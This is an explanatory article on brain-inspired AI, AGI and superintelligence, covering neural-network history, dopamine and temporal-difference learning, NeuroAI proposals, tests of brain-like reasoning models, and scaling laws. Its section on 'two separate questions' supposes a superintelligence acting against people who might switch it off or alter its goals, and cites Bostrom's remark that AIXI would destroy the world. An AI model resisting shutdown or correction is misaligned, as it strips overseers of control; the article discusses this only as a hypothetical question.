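# Brain-inspired AI, superintelligence, and whether it would treat humans as a threat

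## What brain-inspired AI and superintelligence are

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence whose design draws on what scientists know about brains, whether it borrows a single mechanism or a whole architecture. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Researchers connect the two ideas because the human brain is the only example of general intelligence they can study. If engineers could work out how it learns and reasons, they might build a faster, larger version. Researchers disagree about whether they need to draw on the brain to build superintelligence, and about how such a machine would behave towards people.

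### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies between present systems and superintelligence. It is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to learn a new job unaided. Definitions differ in how capable such a system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures both with the test batteries that psychologists use on people, so that a score of 100% means AGI. On that scale, GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). The models did well at reading, writing and mathematics and badly at storing long-term memories. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses a lower threshold. This group, mostly at Google DeepMind, counts a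 system as AGI once it reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2014 passage reprinted in *AI as IA* (2025), he defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about. AlphaGo, a program that beats the best human players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. Bostrom leaves open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious. In an earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields it would have to master. He excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation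 with "the scientific community".

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind use a much stricter definition. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine that surpassed every individual scientist could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not this one, so people who disagree about how near superintelligence is may be using different definitions.

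### How present AI learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. The weights hold what the network has learned. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error.

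A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. For a chess program, it might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss; for a programming task, it might give 1 if the code passes its tests. Since the aim is a high total over time, a system can learn to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later, as a chess player gives up a pawn to win the game. The designers choose how much distant rewards count.

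A world model is a system's internal model of its surroundings, which it can use to predict the results of actions before taking them. A person uses one when they move a glass away from the edge of a table because someone might knock it off. A machine with a good world model can test plans in simulation, where mistakes do no damage.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning for as long as it is in use, as animals do. Most current AI lacks this ability. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a physician, who improves with every patient, with a model, whose weights generally stay frozen from the end of training until its developers train a successor. An LLM can look up documents and use a long record of a conversation, but neither changes its weights.

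### From the model neuron to the transformer

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the ancestor of these networks in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Their model neuron either fires or stays silent. Suppose it has n excitatory inputs, x₁ to xₙ, each worth 1 when active and 0 when not, and a threshold θ. It fires when

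x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ θ

and no inhibitory input is active. A neuron with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only if both are active, which is the logical operation "and". Lower the threshold to 1 and it computes "or". An inhibitory input supplies "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units can carry out a large class of logical expressions, and as an example designed one that reproduces an illusion of touch: a cold object that meets the skin for only a moment feels hot, while longer contact feels cold.

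McCulloch and Pitts set out to describe the nervous system and laid the foundation of AI by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Their work also influenced ordinary computers. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano notes in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* that John von Neumann's 1945 outline of the modern digital computer cited only their paper. Their model could compute but could not learn, because one of its five assumptions was that the structure of the network never changes.

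The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt filled that gap in *The Perceptron* (1958), which described a machine with a "retina" of light-sensitive points, wired at random to a layer of association units that drove a few response units. The response units inhibited one another, so only one could win. Each association unit had a "value", which set how strongly its signals counted. When a pattern first appeared, the winning response was random. The active association units then gained value, which made the same response more likely the next time the pattern appeared. Like today's neural networks, the perceptron stored what it learned in the strength of its connections, not as pictures of what it had seen.

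A third borrowed idea came from vision research. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at one place and angle, while later cells combine these signals and depend less on exact position. Kunihiko Fukushima and then Yann LeCun turned this hierarchy into the convolutional network. The network passes the same small detector across the whole image, so what it learns about edges in one corner applies everywhere. Each layer builds on the one below, from edges to shapes to whole objects.

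The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, dates from 2017 and is less like the brain than the recurrent networks that came before it. Until then, recurrent networks had seemed the most promising approach to language. Their units feed signals back into the network, much as brain circuits do, so the network retains some information about earlier inputs. A transformer has no such loops. It processes a stretch of text all at once, tags each word with its position, and uses an operation called "attention" to calculate how strongly each word bears on the others. It keeps track of its own output by adding that output to its input, which grows longer as it writes.

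Buonomano thinks the word "attention" makes the transformer's mechanism sound more biological than it is. A person's attention selects some information over the rest because of expectation or will, whereas the transformer scores the relations between all pairs of words. Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by stored weights, which are reasonably comparable to synapses (the junctions between neurons). Attention also differs from these operations because it multiplies one set of activities by another, which neurons could not easily do.

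Other neuroscientists see a closer link. Zador and colleagues trace attention in AI to the way the cortex gives its limited resources to relevant inputs. Terrence Sejnowski, one of those colleagues, suggests in The Transmitter's *Are brains and AI converging?* that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, may do something similar to a transformer's attention. That similarity would give no reason to think that engineers took the design from the basal ganglia. The training method, backpropagation, doesn't look biological either. In 1998 Bostrom called it biologically unrealistic and thought it worked well only up to a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it on networks with around a trillion weights.

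### Ways of using brain science

The most modest form of brain-inspired AI borrows one mechanism from the brain. Engineers restate a single finding as an algorithm, and the rest of the system doesn't have to resemble a brain. Convolutional networks came about this way, and the brain's dopamine signals and replay of memories have also served as models.

A more ambitious programme would rebuild the brain's overall system of learning and reward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for AGI that shares the human brain's broad principles of learning and motivation. Its builders would have to know the brain's main learning rules and the drives that steer them, but not the wiring of any particular person's brain. Bostrom described much the same route in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, with programmers copying the basic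 principles and leaving out the biological details. How hard this would be depends largely on how much of the brain's structure is inborn. In 1998 Bostrom guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, but he conceded that the approach could prove unexpectedly difficult if each mental ability depended on its own complicated genetic hardwiring.

Whole-brain emulation aims to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. It requires much less theory than looser forms of brain-inspired AI, but much more measurement. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices, photograph them under microscopes and use software to map all the neurons and their connections, known as the connectome. They would then add a working model of each type of neuron and run the complete model on a very large computer. A sufficiently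 faithful copy would keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the original. Bostrom expected cruder, more distorted copies to come first, and the knowledge gained along the way to contribute to the looser forms of brain-inspired AI.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain in hardware. An ordinary computer keeps memory and processor apart and spends more energy moving data between them than on the arithmetic. A chip such as Intel's Loihi 2 computes only when a signal, called a "spike", arrives. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) see potential for energy savings of several orders of magnitude. Zador and colleagues estimate that the brain uses roughly 20 watts and that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, which would run a brain for some 285,000 years. This comparison somewhat favours the brain, since one training run yields a model that millions of people can use.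 A conventional computer can simulate a neuromorphic chip, though less efficiently, so the chips mainly change energy use. They affect what AI can do only insofar as the energy savings let developers build larger systems.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest systems are LLMs that work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Genewein and colleagues report, among other results, that AI moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux and drafted patches for them, and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about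 tenfold a year. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to be AGI, and name continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning as weak points. Zador and colleagues consider physical work in unfamiliar surroundings another weak point.

### Two separate questions

Whether brain science can lead to superintelligence is an engineering question. Whether a superintelligence would treat humans as a threat depends on its motives, specifically whether it would expect people to switch it off, alter its goals or compete with it for resources, and would act against them for that reason. The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A machine modelled on the human brain need not inherit human rivalries, and a machine without a brain-like design could still come into conflict with people.

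Even if neuroscience leads to superintelligence, the superintelligence would not necessarily be hostile. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument from superintelligence to risk also needs the premise that great intelligence does not bring benevolence with it. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have held that it does, because a more rational being would better understand what is moral and be better able to act on it. Someone who accepts this view can expect neuroscience to produce a superintelligence that treats people well. So can someone who rejects it but trusts the designers to give the machine decent motives.

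The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a mathematical agent that has no neurons and uses no findings about brains. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. No computer can run it in full, and useful approximations remain impractical. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that, as far as anyone can tell, AIXI would destroy the world. He gave no argument for this there, and a machine could destroy the world through indifference without seeing people as a threat. But any reason AIXI had for moving against humans would have to come from its goal and its ability to plan, since there is nothing else in it.

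The questions are connected in one respect, because how people build a machine affects how well they can predict its goals. Bostrom preferred the mathematical approach to the brain-inspired one because it would be more likely to force programmers to understand what they were making, whereas they might get an imitation of the brain to work without knowing why.

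## The case that AI still needs ideas from the brain

NeuroAI researchers argue that brain science has already given AI several of its best ideas and can supply those it still lacks. They accept that larger models may well keep improving, but they argue that some failures result from how engineers build present systems, and that more data and computing power are unlikely to remove them. Zador and colleagues make this case most fully in their report on a 2025 workshop. Believers in the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods and more computing power eventually beat borrowed knowledge, expect more data and computing power to remove these failures too.

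### Dopamine and the prediction error

The closest match between an algorithm and a brain concerns reward. A chess program that loses after sixty moves has to find out which moves were at fault, and the final score gives no hint. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, deals with this by learning at every step. The program keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward lies ahead of each situation, or state. After each step from a state s to the next state s′, it computes a prediction error:

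δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that arrived during the step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than estimated, and the program raises V(s) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, the program lowers V(s).

Suppose a rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then reaches a feeder and finds a pellet worth 1. Every value starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error.

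| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the light | Error at the feeder | Values afterwards (tone, light, feeder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.875 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

On the first trial the pellet is a surprise, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the feeder's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light leads to the feeder, now worth 0.5, so the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. By the third trial the tone has gained value too. After many trials the rat predicts each step correctly and the errors in the table vanish. The tone still comes without warning, so its arrival produces an error of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. If the experimenter then withholds the pellet, the error at the feeder is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

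The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz found this pattern in monkeys. At first, dopamine neurons in the midbrain fired in a burst when the animal got a drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired in response to the signal instead of the juice. When the juice failed to come, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) lists the dopamine result among the findings that engineers turned into algorithms, but Sutton and Barto say they reached the formula independently of Schultz. Reinforcement learning did draw on older research into how animals learn, as the paper also points out. The dopamine result still helps the paper's case, because if evolution and engineers found the same answer to the same problem, the brain may well contain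 other good answers that engineers have not yet found.

### Replay

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, contains "place cells", each of which fires when an animal is at a particular spot. When a rat rests or sleeps, the cells for a route it has taken often fire again in order. According to a widely held theory, this replay lets the brain learn at two speeds. The hippocampus stores an event after one or a few exposures, and replay feeds the new memories to the slower-learning cortex a little at a time. In a single network, fast learning would tend to overwrite old knowledge and slow learning would miss anything that happened only once.

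DeepMind's Atari player, a 2010s program that learned video games from the pixels and the score, uses a counterpart called experience replay. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order adapts to whatever is on the screen and loses what it learned earlier. The program therefore stores each step (the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen) in a large memory and trains on random samples from it, using a form of temporal-difference learning. Engineers had used experience replay since the early 1990s, so this is another case of partial borrowing.

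The Atari player also copies only part of what replay does in animals. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings in which the replayed sequence traces a route towards a goal before the rat sets off, and bends around a barrier that experimenters have just added. The rat seems to be planning as well as remembering. The Atari player only reuses records of what happened, and its skill is fragile. Zador, Escola and colleagues point out that in games such as *Breakout*, a slight change to the rules or to a few pixels can ruin such a system's play, because the system learns which pixels call for which action and doesn't need to know about balls, bats or bouncing.

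### Three gaps

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers from neuroscience, AI, robotics and related fields. The meeting's report lists three gaps in current AI: physical interaction, learning, and the use of energy and data.

Animals handle the physical world well partly because their brains and bodies evolved together. A fly's visual system suits the patterns of motion its own flight produces. Tendons store and release energy like springs, which spares the nervous system some of the work of walking. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Robot makers usually have separate teams design the body and the controller, and they choose rigid bodies because these are easier to model. Zador and colleagues propose designing the body and controller together. They also want robots to learn by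 predicting the results of their own movements, in the same order as infants, who first watch, then act and note what changes, then experiment to find causes. An LLM knows the word "heavy" from the words around it, without the months of picking things up that a child has had before hearing it.

This argument is stronger for robots than for understanding in general. In a longer version of the workshop report, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) grant that LLMs seem to have some internal model of the world even when trained on text alone, though they add that not everyone agrees.

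AI still lacks continual learning. Developers can keep training a finished model, but new material damages what it knew before. One idea from the brain is to combine the fast learning of the hippocampus with the slow learning of the cortex, and to extend this to many speeds, with some synapses changing within seconds and others only after hours. Chemical signals control the process. Dopamine carries the prediction error, noradrenaline marks novelty and favours exploring over sticking with what works, and acetylcholine affects when synapses can change.

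Brittleness is part of the same gap, and the workshop proposes addressing it with a stack of controllers. The reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, far too fast for the cortex to take part. When new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum detects the slip of the image, recalibrates over hours or days, and then transfers the new setting to a faster circuit. A robot built this way would have simple lower layers with mathematical guarantees of safety and flexible, learned layers above them, so its reflexes would still work if its planning failed.

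The third gap includes energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, while a leading training run takes 50 gigawatt-hours. Training also uses more energy than it used to. Zador, Escola and colleagues put the figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at a little over 1 gigawatt-hour. The workshop report attributes much of the brain's advantage to sparseness. Only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, while a standard transformer uses all its weights at every step (many recent models use only some of them). Brains also reuse the same circuits through feedback, where a transformer stacks more layers. The proposed remedy is sparse, spike-driven computing on neuromorphic chips, with algorithms that suit them.

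The difference in data is starker. By the age of 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is roughly 100,000 times as much. But the child also sees, touches and talks to people, and starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A fair comparison would count some of evolution's trial and error as part of the child's training. Zador and colleagues conclude that engineers should copy this head start. Developers now begin training from random weights, whereas a genome gives compact rules for growing a network that already contains useful structure, such as detectors for edges. Steven Byrnes's theory of brain-like AGI also depends on how much of the brain's ability comes from that inborn structure and how much from its learning rule.

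Of the three gaps, the learning gap matters most for superintelligence. The energy gap doesn't stop a company that can pay for 50 gigawatt-hours, and a machine could outthink every scientist without being able to cook. But by the definition used here, AGI has to be able to learn a new job unaided. The DeepMind researchers quoted earlier, who have no stake in NeuroAI, also name continual learning as a weak point of current models. Their agreement is evidence that the weakness is real, but it doesn't settle whether the solution has to come from the brain.

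### Animals first

Zador, Escola and colleagues want to measure progress by comparing machines with animals. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell the machine from the human. A robotic or simulated animal would pass their embodied Turing test if nobody could distinguish its behaviour from that of the living species. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to leap through trees. Researchers would start with worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Neuroscientists already have detailed recordings of these animals' movements and neural activity, and physics simulators let researchers test a virtual mouse without building a physical one.

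The test is based on an argument about evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and works only because much older skills of perception and movement support it. If so, most of the work in building general AI is matching what animals can do, and the remaining step to human intelligence is comparatively small.

AI has not developed in that order. Since 2022, LLMs have proved theorems and rewritten large programs, yet the 2026 workshop report says that AI still cannot clear a dinner table. Whatever supports abstract thought in people, a machine can evidently do a good deal of mathematics without a squirrel's agility. The longer workshop report makes the weaker claim that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But all those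 examples come from a single evolutionary history in which nothing without a body could have survived. They show that embodied creatures can become intelligent, but not that intelligence requires a body. The artificial beaver is still a good test of physical competence.

### Adding the missing parts to language models

Other researchers would keep the LLM and build around it. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) compare LLMs to the cortex. An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text and correcting its errors. In the theory of predictive coding, the cortex works in much the same way, with higher areas sending down predictions and lower areas sending back the errors. The researchers think current models lack three things that the best versions of this theory include: actions, compositional structure and episodic memory.

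For actions, they propose two separate networks. The world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The policy network chooses the action and sends the world model a copy of the command, as motor areas do in the brain, so the system can compare the predicted result with the real one. Their example is shopping for ripe avocados. A shopper finds out whether an avocado is soft by pressing it, while an LLM can produce the sentence "This avocado is soft" without doing so.

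Compositional structure means building big tasks out of reusable smaller ones. A trip to the shop breaks down into walking to the door, driving and parking, and driving can be reused for going to work. In the proposed design, a high-level state or action sets up a small network for the level below, and that network runs until it reaches its subgoal or fails. Episodic memory sits at the top, as the hippocampus does in the brain. It would store surprising events and play back new combinations of them during an offline "sleep" phase, so the model could keep updating its knowledge. This would include the replay of new routes, which the Atari player left out.

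Rao and colleagues acknowledge that LLM agents already act in a sense, since a model can call a tool or treat each word it writes as an action. But they argue that mixing actions with predictions in one network makes it harder to transfer knowledge to new tasks. Earlier, smaller versions of their model could break objects into parts and plan routes through mazes. For LLMs, the architecture is so far a proposal, and the promised gains in energy use, reliability and safety are hypotheses.

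The neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang would copy more of the brain's anatomy. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (2026), Wang proposes a trainable model that includes the brain's wiring and cell types, with the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, at its centre. A small forerunner learned a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without notice. When the researchers switched off one type of inhibitory neuron in the model, its performance fell to chance. This is useful evidence about how brains switch rules, but it doesn't show that a network with realistic inhibitory neurons sorts cards better than one without them, which an engineer would need to know before copying the design.

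### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

One recent system seemed to supply the missing proof that brain-like design improves performance. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network with 27 million weights that learned from about 1,000 examples, with no earlier training on text. It scored 40.3% on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-1, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The small network also solved nearly all of a set of extremely hard Sudokus, on which the leading LLMs of the time scored zero.

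Wang and colleagues credited three principles of the brain: a hierarchy of areas, different speeds at different levels, and feedback connections. The model has a fast module and a slow one, each with an internal state. While the slow state stays fixed, the fast module updates its own state several times:

fast state ← f(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

The slow module then updates once, using the result, and the fast module starts afresh from the new context:

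slow state ← g(slow state, fast state)

After a few such cycles the model produces an answer. It then either stops or feeds its internal states back in for another round, up to a limit. The slow module is supposed to plan while the fast one works out details. Alternating between them also addresses an old weakness of recurrent networks, which tend to settle on an answer too early, so that further steps change nothing.

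ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested the system. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that the model scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers replaced the two-speed network with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score came within about 5 percentage points of the original, even though nobody had tuned the transformer. The original may owe part of its small lead to using more computation.

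The outer loop, which lets the model revise its answer, mattered much more. Allowing a single revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher even when it answered in one. The model trains on worked examples of the puzzles it will face, but never on the answers it has to give. When the researchers removed all the other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. The model is also far from general reasoning, because it identifies each puzzle by a code it must have seen in training and so cannot attempt an entirely new one without further training.

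Later work supports the same conclusion. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with one tiny network of 7 million weights, applied repeatedly, and reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared designs on Sudoku. Networks that refined their answer over 16 steps kept improving, while networks without this ability continued to perform poorly. A recurrent transformer with a single state completely solved slightly more puzzles than the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model's two levels also did not keep to their supposed roles. On Sudoku the slow state held the developing solution, but on mazes the fast state held the partial route.

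So of the three principles, feedback helped and the two-speed hierarchy added little. Supporters of NeuroAI can fairly count feedback in their favor, since the workshop report says present AI has too little of it. But engineers had built recurrent networks for decades and had already made transformers that pass their own output through the same layers again, so they did not need a new discovery about the cortex to try feedback here.

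### The cognitive-map planner

The planner that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026 has a closer tie to biology. The team, from Tsinghua University, Graz University of Technology and Italy's National Research Council, set out to explain the imagined routes in the rat's hippocampus and then put the explanation to work. A cognitive map, in their sense, turns relations between situations into distances and directions. The system explores, and learns to give each situation a position in a space of around 1,000 dimensions so that every action amounts to a step in some direction. It also learns a matrix W that works backwards, from a change of position to the action that caused it. To plan, it takes the difference between the goal and the present position and computes

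preference for each action = W(goal − present position) + noise

The system picks the best available action, predicts where it would lead without carrying it out, and repeats. Noise makes it simulate several different routes, and the next step tends to correct a bad one because it again points towards the goal. The system learns without backpropagation, using only local rules that adjust each connection based on the activity at its two ends.

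Lin and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of problem. In a simulated arena, it produced varied routes much like those recorded in rats, including routes through a quarter of the arena that it had never visited. In a random network of 32 points, most of its paths were the shortest possible or close to it. In the hardest task, it had to break a silhouette into given building blocks. After practising on shapes made of five blocks, it succeeded almost every time on shapes made of eight, and it could add blocks to reach a new target shape without further learning.

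The planner visited far fewer points than standard search algorithms before finding a path, and it needed no time to replan when the goal changed. But the search algorithms found the best paths, and the planner's paths got somewhat worse as the networks grew larger. The planner clearly beat a reinforcement-learning system on the silhouettes when each method could make fewer than 20 attempts. It can get stuck behind a U-shaped obstacle unless the researchers turn up the noise. They also gave it a way of representing silhouettes that already reflected how shapes combine, and an intelligent system that had to find such a representation itself would face a much harder problem.

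The TU Graz planner is better evidence for borrowing from the brain than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, because the mechanism taken from neuroscience produces the result. However, the evidence is limited to small, well-defined problems. 5min.at's *Forschende der TU Graz präsentieren neuartiges KI-Modell* reports that the researchers stress the planner is no competitor to LLMs, and Wolfgang Maass, the senior author, describes the work as at a fairly early stage. Its energy advantage also hasn't been demonstrated in hardware. The published comparisons cover the number of points visited and planning time, and the expected savings depend on chips that compute where they store data. Maass's group is working with Intel and an American startup to put the algorithms on such chips, according to the Columbus Post.

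### Who pays for the work

Much of the money comes from governments and charities. The National Science Foundation convened the 2025 workshop. It also funds Rao's group, as do the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Companies are involved on a smaller scale. For example, the Singapore firm Sapient Intelligence built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with researchers at Tsinghua.

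Astera, an American non-profit, is unusual in aiming directly at AGI. Its *Neuro-AI* describes an in-house team that looks to neuroscience for the principles of "human-like" AGI and doesn't need to raise funds, make a profit or publish. The team's research questions include how an agent keeps learning in a changing world and how it connects a rare reward with the actions that earned it, which is the problem Sutton and Barto devised temporal-difference learning to solve. The team measures its progress on tasks that people still do much better than the best AI.

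These budgets are small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that industry invests in AI, nearly all of which goes into transformers, according to Zador and colleagues. They argue that public money should make up the difference because every major design in AI's history, including the transformer, came from academic research and industry only scaled it up. However, the transformer came from a team at Google, and Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks for reading handwriting at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company.

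## The case that computing power and general methods are enough

Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on transformers, betting that AI can go much further without new help from neuroscience. At first, the evidence for this bet was the history of AI research and measurements on small language models. Since autumn 2026, the evidence has also included some of the hardest results in mathematics.

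### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-invented temporal-difference learning, argued from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Over seventy years of AI research, he wrote, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. In his view, this is because the available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what its designers know. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes the carefully designed one.

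Chess is his first example. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed in 1997 when a machine beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, though the program also learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, convolutional networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple solid shapes.

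Sutton concludes that designers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computing power. He argues that they should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other minds, because the world is too complex for anyone to write down and a machine has to be able to discover such things itself.

This lesson counts against some kinds of brain-inspired AI more than others. Zador and colleagues want networks to start with useful structure, like the structure a genome provides, and Sutton's argument applies directly to that proposal. It doesn't apply to a general learning rule copied from the brain, because a learning rule is what he would build in. Even convolution, one of the few fixed structures that he says modern vision systems keep, came from research on the visual cortex.

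Sutton also chose his four fields himself rather than surveying AI research, and his explanation depends on computing continuing to get cheaper. Dean Buonomano, the neuroscientist who doubts that attention in transformers is biological, accepts that part of the explanation. He argues in The Transmitter that as long as AI runs on digital computers, it will advance at the speed of the hardware, while neuroscience moves slowly.

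### Scaling laws

The bitter lesson gives no figure for how much extra computing power helps, but Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) supplied one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The group, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers with between under a thousand and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of text from the web. They measured each model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. A model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would have a loss of 0.

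When the researchers chose the best model size for each budget and had enough data, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. If C grows tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3, meaning it typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the computing power raises that probability to about 7%, and a million times raises it to about 22%. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a millionfold increase takes six years.

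These returns are poor, but their predictability made it easier for companies to justify very large training runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reviews later measurements and reports an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all of them when researchers fit a pure power law. It also describes how OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code.

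Kaplan and colleagues also found that a transformer's proportions have little effect on its loss when the number of weights is held fixed. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That result encouraged people who would rather enlarge a design than rethink it. But the comparison covered only transformers, so it provides little evidence about designs that learn continually. Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach a given loss. This narrows the gap in data between machines and children, though the gap is still large, at roughly 100,000 times.

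No theory guarantees that the curve continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local rules that hold over the range in which someone has measured them, and gives the usual form with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α

No model can predict every word of a text, so enlarging the model reduces only the loss above a minimum, L∞. Loss is also an indirect measure of what people care about, since no formula converts an 11% reduction into theorems proved or jobs done. The 2020 scaling law describes only the first stage of training. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, and they let models reason at length before answering.

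The approach has kept working so far. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article on the doubters from the news site Transformer, found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. The doubters include Yann LeCun and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field now needs research again, "just with big computers".

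### Why Sutton doubts language models

Sutton also has doubts. In a September 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that LLMs are a dead end because they cannot learn on the job. He also questioned whether they are an example of his own lesson, since they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge from what people have written. Rogers (2026) quotes this remark in a talk and asks why, if computing power is the whole answer, developers also have to increase the data, and why models do worse on material unlike what they trained on.

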